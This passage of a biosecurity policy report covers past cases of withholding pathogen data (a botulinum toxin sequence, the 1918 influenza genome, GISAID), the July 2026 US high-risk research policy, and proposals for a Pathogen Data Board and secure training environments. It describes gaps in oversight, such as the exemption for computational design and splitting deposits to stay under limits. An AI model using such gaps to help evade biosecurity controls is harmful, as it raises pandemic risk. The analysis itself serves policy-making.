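In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the scientists said that no existing antitoxin worked against this one. They published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the genetic sequence, which they planned to keep secret until there was an antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

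The authors themselves decided to withhold the sequence. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the journal's editors agreed to a request from Stephen Arnon, who led the research. The editors also consulted David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, who called the authors' choice "responsible and prudent" in GBH's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014). The authors had talked to officials at several government agencies, who do not seem to have asked for secrecy. In a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) disclaimed any recommendation to withhold the sequence.

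Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin then tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin worked against it, making it less dangerous than the first reports had suggested, according to CIDRAP. That removed the reason for secrecy, and the sequence is now public.

This restriction went more smoothly than the H5N1 plan, partly because it was easier to carry out. Botulism does not spread from person to person, so health laboratories around the world did not need the sequence to watch for an outbreak. The researchers had also said from the start what condition would end the secrecy, and a laboratory could test whether it had been met.

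The researchers who withheld the toxin's sequence were judging their own discovery, and they were wrong on the most important point. Withholding a sequence makes it harder for outsiders to check the claim that justifies withholding it. Other laboratories did eventually test the toxin. A rule for hazardous data could require such a test by giving a second laboratory access as soon as the first one asks for secrecy.

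### The 1918 influenza genome

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. In October 2005 American scientists published the last parts of the virus's genome in *Nature*, and a second team reported in *Science* that it had used the genome to reconstruct the virus. The scientists wanted to know why the pandemic had been so deadly and how to recognize a similar virus.

The security review came only after journals had accepted the work, when the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, asked the NSABB for its opinion. The board, which had begun meeting only that summer, voted unanimously for publication and asked for text explaining the public health benefits to be added. In an editorial, Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, objected to the last-minute intervention. He wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it, unless the government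 had classified it.

The review therefore did not restrict anything, and it probably could not have. CDC soon added the reconstructed virus itself to the list of select agents, so laboratories need federal registration to possess it, but officials let information about the virus circulate freely.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy did not accept that distinction. They argued in *The New York Times* that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon, and that publishing it was extremely foolish. Defenders replied that publication would help scientists develop vaccines and drugs. Researchers have learned a good deal from the genome in the 21 years since, and nobody is publicly known to have misused it. But that is weak evidence about the risk of a rare and catastrophic event, and the board was judging the risk with the technology of 2005 in mind. Making DNA has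 since become much cheaper, and AI models can now learn from genomes. The board could not make its approval temporary, because nobody can withdraw a published genome.

### GISAID

The GISAID database was created because scientists and governments were keeping influenza data to themselves. Some feared that foreign researchers would publish first, or that companies would use the data to make vaccines and sell them at prices the country of origin could not afford. A group of scientists proposed the database in 2006, with rules to protect contributors, and it opened in 2008. Users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share the data with anyone who has not registered.

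These rules encouraged sharing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world gave GISAID more than 15 million genomes of the virus, and health agencies relied on them to track new variants. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa used GISAID to share the first genomes of the Omicron variant within days of noticing it. Many contributors might have shared less, or later, if a fully open archive had been the only choice. GISAID is a good counterexample to the assumption, common among defenders of openness, that any restriction reduces the supply of data.

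The ban on redistributing data also has a drawback. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases, where anyone could combine them with other data and republish the results.

The more serious complaints are about how GISAID is run. In 2023 Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen reported in *Science* that researchers had lost access without a clear explanation and that it was hard to find out who made the decisions. That March, GISAID suspended several scientists who had analyzed genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said the scientists had broken its terms, which they denied, and it later restored their access. Whoever was right, GISAID wrote the rules, accused the scientists of breaking them and decided the penalty.

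GISAID would do little to keep data from a patient attacker, since anyone with a plausible identity can join. Under NIH's draft policy, a repository that only requires registration does not count as controlled access. GISAID is closest to BDL-1, the lowest restricted level in the Biosecurity Data Levels, but lacks the monitoring that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Pathoplexus, a newer virus database, has tried to keep the benefits for contributors with a milder rule. Since 2024, it has let them restrict how others use their data for up to a year, after which the data becomes fully open.

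### Narrow, temporary and reviewable limits

The table separates NIH's controls on individual genetic records from its former controls on pooled results, because they ended so differently.

| Data | Who decided | Standard | How long | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual genetic records | NIH committees | Participants' consent and the approved purpose | No end date | Mostly, with some serious lapses |
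| Pooled genetic results | NIH | Risk of identifying a participant | Ten years for most studies | Partly; similar results stayed public |
| Botulinum sequence | The authors, with the editors' agreement | No working antitoxin | Until the threat proved smaller | Apparently |
| 1918 influenza genome | The journals, on the NSABB's advice | Benefits weighed against misuse | No limit on the data | Not applicable |
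| GISAID genomes | GISAID | Identity and acceptance of terms | No end date | Largely, but it was not meant to stop attackers |

A narrow limit seems to work best when it covers data that people cannot easily get elsewhere. The sequence withheld in the botulinum case was new, and very few people had it. NIH's limit on pooled results covered a whole class of data that was also appearing in journals, so it inconvenienced scientists without giving participants much protection. This contrast supports Bloomfield and colleagues' decision to restrict only newly created data. It also suggests checking, before restricting a dataset, whether the same measurements will appear in a paper's supplement.

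A time limit on withholding data needs an end date or a test that somebody has to act on. The botulinum authors named a test, but NIH did not set one for pooled data, and that restriction lasted a decade. NIH's pause on sharing AI models also has no end date. For pathogen data, one possible test is the arrival of a vaccine. But a table of measurements might become more dangerous over time if better models could learn more from it, so a review would have to consider new AI capabilities as well as new medicines.

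GISAID's suspended users and NIH's rejected applicants had little recourse beyond the organization that had suspended or rejected them. An appeal to an outside body would have helped them, and it might also make a strict rule easier for scientists to accept. It would not have caught the Cleveland State professor, because the committee approved him. Catching people like him requires checks after approval, and NIH made few of them.

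All these lessons come from data whose release would have done limited or uncertain harm, so NIH could risk reopening access to pooled results on the evidence that no harm had occurred. A government could not wait for the same kind of evidence about a possible pandemic virus and would have to rely on experiments with AI models instead. It would also have to accept that a later review could not correct the mistake of lifting a limit too early.

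## Who should decide, by what criteria and how quickly

The United States already reviews dangerous pathogen research under rules that the government rewrote in July 2026. Those rules mainly govern experiments, but any federal limit on pathogen data would probably build on them. Over 14 years, officials have tried defining the danger by a list that anyone can check and by a judgment about risk. They would have to choose between the same two approaches when writing a rule on data.

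### From the 2012 lists to the 2024 categories

The first government-wide policy appeared on March 29, 2012, the day the NSABB met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. It required federal agencies to compare their projects with a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and a list of seven experimental effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If a project matched both lists, the agency had to assess whether it was dual-use research of concern. If the agency could not reduce the risk in other ways, it could classify the work, stop funding it or ask the scientists to leave details out of their papers.

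A 2014 policy gave universities part of the responsibility for reviewing dual-use research. NIH applied it to awards from January 2015 and gave institutions until that September to put it into practice, with an internal review committee and a contact person for dual-use questions. In 2017 the White House added guidance on pre-funding review of work that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic.

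The lists were easy to apply, but a scientist working with an unlisted virus could avoid the dual-use review. The 2024 policy covered many more pathogens and merged the separate systems into one with two categories: dual-use research of concern (Category 1) and research that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (Category 2). NIH explained in its plan for carrying out the policy that scientists had to assess for themselves whether their work fell into either category. COGR wrote that universities had been especially eager to see that plan because NIH funds most of the research the policy covered.

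The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June NIH required all its grantees to search their current research for "dangerous" gain-of-function projects, and refused to consider exceptions for any that met the definition. The replacement policy came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

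### The July 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on July 20. The policy replaces lists of pathogens with what it calls a "risk-based approach," and it applies to any microorganism or infectious material that can cause disease or other harm. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, weakening a vaccine's protection and re-creating an extinct pathogen. The policy also bans federal funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern," and for research elsewhere abroad by people or institutions of concern.

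Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but with a lower risk, can still get federal money after a review:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project could fall under the definition.
2. If it could, a university committee of at least five members works with the scientist on an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the committee and the scientist write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
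4. A single federal review board, serving all agencies, recommends whether to fund the project. It should take no more than 90 days "to the extent practicable," or 30 days for an expedited review in a declared emergency or a case critical to national security.
5. The funding agency decides.

The policy calls this board an independent third-party review body. It is more independent than having each agency review only its own grants, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up and can reject its advice. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that public oversight outside the department that funds the research would need an act of Congress.

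A scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpectedly dangerous project could lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Awards must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, so a university that knowingly makes a false declaration could face a fraud suit. The board may audit up to a quarter of declarations that a project is outside the definition. Scientists with borderline projects therefore have good reason to declare that they fall within it, and the board could end up with a long queue of harmless projects.

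### What the policy means for data and AI

The policy has no rule on depositing data or using it to train AI, but a few of its provisions could affect both. Scientists must consider "informational" risks, and an "information hazard" can count as a negative consequence. A plan to reduce risks can include telling journals about a paper before submitting it and "other information sharing management." Since the plan becomes a condition of funding, the review board could probably recommend controlled access to a dataset.

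However, the board could do so only for projects that reach it. An experiment can be safe to carry out and still produce measurements that would help train a dangerous model. If the experiment does not meet the definition, the board never sees it, and the data follow the ordinary sharing rules.

The provisions on publishing are weaker. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Universities must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy does not specify whether this covers a table of results.

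Purely computational research is almost entirely exempt from the policy. A scientist may use federal money to develop a model, or even design new forms of a biological agent on a computer, as long as no country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make the design in a laboratory. The White House science office, OSTP, will lead a group of agencies that monitors developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives this group no power to restrict a model or a dataset.

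The exemption is reasonable for a policy about laboratory work, because a computer model cannot leak a virus. As a result, though, the government reviews experiments that might create a more dangerous pathogen, but not the training of a model that might help someone design one.

### Reception and the November date

The government's preparedness agency, ASPR, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with "a single, clear standard". According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in a newspaper article, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue and that everyone involved in biomedical research must assess and report risks.

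Many scientists find the standard unclear. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports both views in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

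Lipsitch's complaint is the most telling because he wants the policy to work. The uncertainty arises partly because the policy bans research with particular outcomes outright, but adds in a footnote that reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same proposal is banned.

The delay also holds up research. Huxiu reports that 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 are still on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which critics consider a poor example of a pandemic threat because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), such projects must wait until the agencies issue guidance and the review board exists.

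The board was due by October 18 and the agencies' guidance by November 17, 120 days after the policy's date. NIH appears to have missed the November deadline. In late November, *Immediate*, a Harvard Medical School list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance and described the flagged projects as paused. But the policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, so NIH could still be on time under that deadline.

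### The proposed Pathogen Data Board

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* propose that Congress create a separate body for data, the Pathogen Data Board, made up of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that define restricted data by virus family, the property scientists measure and the number of measurements. A hypothetical rule might restrict "more than 1,000 measurements of immune evasion in any listed virus family." A scientist could check a project against such a rule in a few minutes.

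In July, the government did the opposite and replaced lists with judgments about risk. For data, a list seems better. The main weakness of the 2012 lists was that an unlisted pathogen could turn out to be dangerous, and the board could reduce that problem by updating its list regularly. A vague rule would be harder to fix, because far more people handle data than run high-risk experiments, and few of them have a biosafety office to consult.

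A laboratory could stay under a limit on the number of measurements by publishing its results in several parts, so the board would have to add up related deposits from the same project. It would also need to consider whether datasets from different laboratories are more dangerous together, which no single scientist can judge.

Lead scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board. A university or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, much as companies can appeal some Environmental Protection Agency decisions to a tribunal.

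The proposal calls for a neutral arbiter because NIH has often both funded research and supervised its safety, and has left much of the checking to committees inside the universities it funds. Such an agency may be too lenient with work it has chosen to support. It can also be too strict if it fears a scandal more than it values a particular study. A separate board would avoid the first problem but could make the second worse, since refusing would be the safer choice for its members too, and this makes the right of appeal more important.

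The authors also want guaranteed response times, in reaction to NIH's slow decisions on genetic data, but they don't say how many days. The July policy's timetable would be a poor model, because even an expedited review can take 30 days. In 2020 the United States declared a public health emergency on January 31. A 30-day review that began that day would have ended on March 1, seven weeks after the first coronavirus genome appeared. That wait might be acceptable for a risky experiment, but not for a vaccine designer who needs a file.

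A deadline also needs a rule for requests the reviewers don't decide in time. Approving them automatically could let an overworked committee release something dangerous by accident, while refusing them automatically would leave applicants with no protection against delay. One solution would be to approve late requests automatically at the lower levels and send those at the highest levels to the appeal body.

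Finally, the board's rules would apply to everyone, including companies that take no federal money. The July policy does this only in part. A university with federal life-sciences funding must check all its research and report privately funded projects that might meet the definition. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though refusing could affect its chances of getting federal money later. A company that never expects to apply for federal money can ignore the encouragement. To bind such a company, Congress would have to pass a law that could survive a free-speech challenge.

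### Trusted research environments and what they cost

The board would require a trusted research environment for the most hazardous data. Scientists would send their code to the data, as users of OpenSAFELY do, and a reviewer would check the results before releasing them. American scientists already use a national collection of COVID-19 patient records this way.

Training an AI model requires more precautions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends isolated machines that accept no connections from the internet, tight control over the software users install, and summaries instead of raw sequences wherever summaries are enough. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay on the system. Reviewers who now check results for private information would also check them for dangerous sequences and instructions.

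The last of these checks may be the hardest. A reviewer can read a chart in a minute, but a model can produce a million predictions, which together might reveal much of what the restricted data contained. The system would have to limit how many predictions a user could take away, which would make it less useful for projects that need to compare many variants.

The authors call these systems expensive but give no figures. The cost of the computing can be estimated roughly. Training usually takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* the number of units of data it processes, such as letters of a sequence. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour to rent:

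| Model | Parameters | Units of data | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly large protein model | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1,250 | $3,750 |
| A DNA model about the size of the largest Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 1.5 million | $4.5 million |

These costs are for one successful run at ordinary commercial prices. Scientists usually need many runs, and secure machines cost more. Even so, computing should be affordable for most protein models. Staff would probably cost more than computing, because even a small model would need people to vet users, maintain the software and check results.

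Under the proposal, Congress would pay to build a shared system, and users' fees would help support it. Fees would be a problem for scientists already disadvantaged by controlled access. A well-funded company could pay them easily, but a small public-health laboratory in a country that supplied the virus samples might not be able to. The government could waive the fees for such laboratories at little cost if most of the system's costs are fixed.

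### Five criteria and where they conflict

In principle, the decision depends on whether the expected harm of open release exceeds its benefit. Let *p* be the extra chance of a catastrophe if a dataset is open instead of controlled, *H* the harm the catastrophe would do, and *B* the benefit lost through control. Control is worthwhile if *pH* > *B*. Suppose open release would save 20 lives through faster research, and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. Control is then worthwhile if *p* is greater than 20 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 500,000.

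Nobody can estimate such a small probability for a single dataset. An expert whose estimate was off by a factor of ten would be doing well, but could still easily reach the wrong decision. Reviewers therefore have to rely on criteria that are easier to judge. The main candidates are the severity of the possible harm, how much the data add to what is already public, their value for defense, whether a mistake can be reversed, and whether scientists can understand the rule in advance.

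Three invented datasets show how the first three criteria can disagree:

| Dataset | Severity | Added ability | Defensive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of vaccine escape in a virus that is now spreading | Moderate | Low, since similar data are public | High |
| The first large survey of a dangerous trait in a little-studied virus family | Very high | High | Uncertain |
| One more genome of a well-known deadly virus | Very high | Very low | Moderate |

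A reviewer who judged data by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities would restrict only the survey. This is more sensible than considering only severity, which would lead the reviewer to restrict the genome too. Restricting the genome would achieve almost nothing, because an attacker could use the genomes already online.

But added ability is the hardest criterion to turn into a clear rule. How much a dataset adds changes as other data become public, so a scientist writing a grant application cannot know how much theirs will add three years later. If datasets were judged one at a time, each approval would also make the next one look less important.

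The criteria of defensive value and severity often conflict, because the same measurements can help a vaccine company or an attacker. High defensive value is therefore a strong reason to give vaccine companies quick access, but a weaker reason to let anyone download the file anonymously.

An agency can release a file later but cannot recall it, which seems to favor withholding. During an outbreak, though, delay can lead to deaths, which are also irreversible. Reversibility is therefore a stronger reason for caution in ordinary years, when waiting a few months rarely leads to deaths.

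The most workable arrangement would use the criteria at different stages. The board could write its list based on severity and added ability, test the list with experiments and revise it every year or so. Scientists and local committees would only have to apply the list. Defensive value would determine who gets access and how fast. Some decisions about individual datasets would be wrong, but scientists would know which rules applied to them, and the board could correct a bad category for everyone at once.

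### One dataset from application to model

The virus laboratory with its table of antibody measurements shows who has the power to restrict data at each step:

| Step | Who can restrict the table now | Who could under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application | The scientists, if NIH approves limits in their data plan | A local committee applying the Pathogen Data Board's list |
| Funding decision | The funding agency, on the federal review board's advice, if the experiment meets the July definition | The Pathogen Data Board, for the most worrying data |
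| Experiments | The scientists, by asking NIH to change the plan | The local committee, if the results belong at a higher level |
| Deposit | The repository, if it offers controlled access | The repository, which would have to apply the required controls |
| Publication | The scientists and the journal | The same people, but the rules would keep the table out of the supplement |
| Model training | The AI developer | The operator of the secure system |

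Scientists first write a data management and sharing plan. If they do not propose limits in it, NIH is unlikely to add them. Since October 5, 2026, NIH has not required these plans for its career development awards, which support individual scientists early in their careers, according to Harvard Medical School. The change reduces paperwork but removes the usual place to record that a dataset needs protection.

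The same scientists must now declare whether the experiment could be dangerous gain-of-function research. If it could, the federal board will review it and may suggest limits on sharing the results. An experiment that only measures existing variants and creates no new risk probably will not count as such research. The Pathogen Data Board's list would cover the table in both cases, because the list depends on what the data describe, not on how scientists produced them.

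If the measurements turn out to be more informative than expected, the scientists can ask NIH to approve a new plan. Since October, they have also had to notify NIH of changes through their regular progress reports. Those reports are usually annual, so a scientist who discovers a problem in the second month should not wait for the next one. The July policy requires scientists to stop a dangerous experiment at once and report it within 24 hours. A data rule could similarly require them to withhold a file while a committee reviews it.

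Most of these powers end when the data is deposited. If the table goes to an open repository, anyone can copy it within minutes. The journal can still ask the authors to remove it from the supplement, but that would make little difference. Once the table is public, only an AI company's own filter can keep the data out of its model.

Under the proposals, the company's scientists would have to apply to use the table. If they trained a model on it inside the secure system, the operator could refuse to let them take the model out. A company that trained elsewhere on data from before the rules would only have to disclose its categories of biological data, and only if Congress adopted the Belfer Center's plan.

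Another check comes after training, when someone tries to have a designed sequence made. By July 13, 2027, federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. Good screening would lower the risk from every dataset that is already public, although the requirement does not control data or bind buyers without federal money. The quality of screening should therefore also affect how strict the board needs to be.

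### When other countries publish

None of these steps prevents a laboratory abroad from making the same measurements and posting them. Suppose ten foreign laboratories could do the work, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing the results openly. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With only three such laboratories, it is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. A limit in one country is therefore much more useful for data that few laboratories can produce. For other data, it may delay open publication by only a few years.

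The July policy does little to improve these odds. It encourages other countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research and requires foreign laboratories that receive American money to meet American safety standards. But it also bans funding in countries of concern, so the United States cannot attach conditions to grants there. The ban may be justified for other reasons, but the United States would have to find other ways to persuade those governments on data.

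*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues that no country gains from the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and cites the Human Genome Project as evidence that countries can agree on rules for data. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because an agreement to withhold data is harder to verify than an agreement to publish it. When the project's leaders agreed in 1996 to publish sequences quickly, anyone could check whether a laboratory was doing so. But a laboratory that privately shares files it promised to withhold looks the same from outside as one that keeps its promise.

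Existing databases would also have to cooperate. The American archive GenBank exchanges sequences daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan, so a sequence that one accepts soon appears in all three. A rule for only one archive would therefore be ineffective, but the few organizations that run them could apply a common rule to much of the world's sequence data. Functional data are more scattered, and no comparable network controls them.

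Global negotiations have mostly aimed to increase sharing. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement but left its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to later talks. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would provide some of their vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Negotiators aimed to finish it for the World Health Assembly in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. The United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the organization.

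The annex and the data proposals do not have to conflict, because the annex concerns samples and sequences, while the strictest data controls concern measurements of what viruses do. A conflict is more likely at BDL-1, which would put sequences behind a login. Countries that supply samples might accept registration, as many have with GISAID, but they would probably object if an American board could refuse their scientists access.

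A worldwide treaty may not be necessary at first. If Pannu is right that only a few dozen laboratories produce the most hazardous data, the countries that host them could start with a common list and recognize one another's approved users. Their funders could apply the list through grant conditions without waiting for legislation. China would need to take part for the arrangement to last, but the July policy makes scientific cooperation with China harder.
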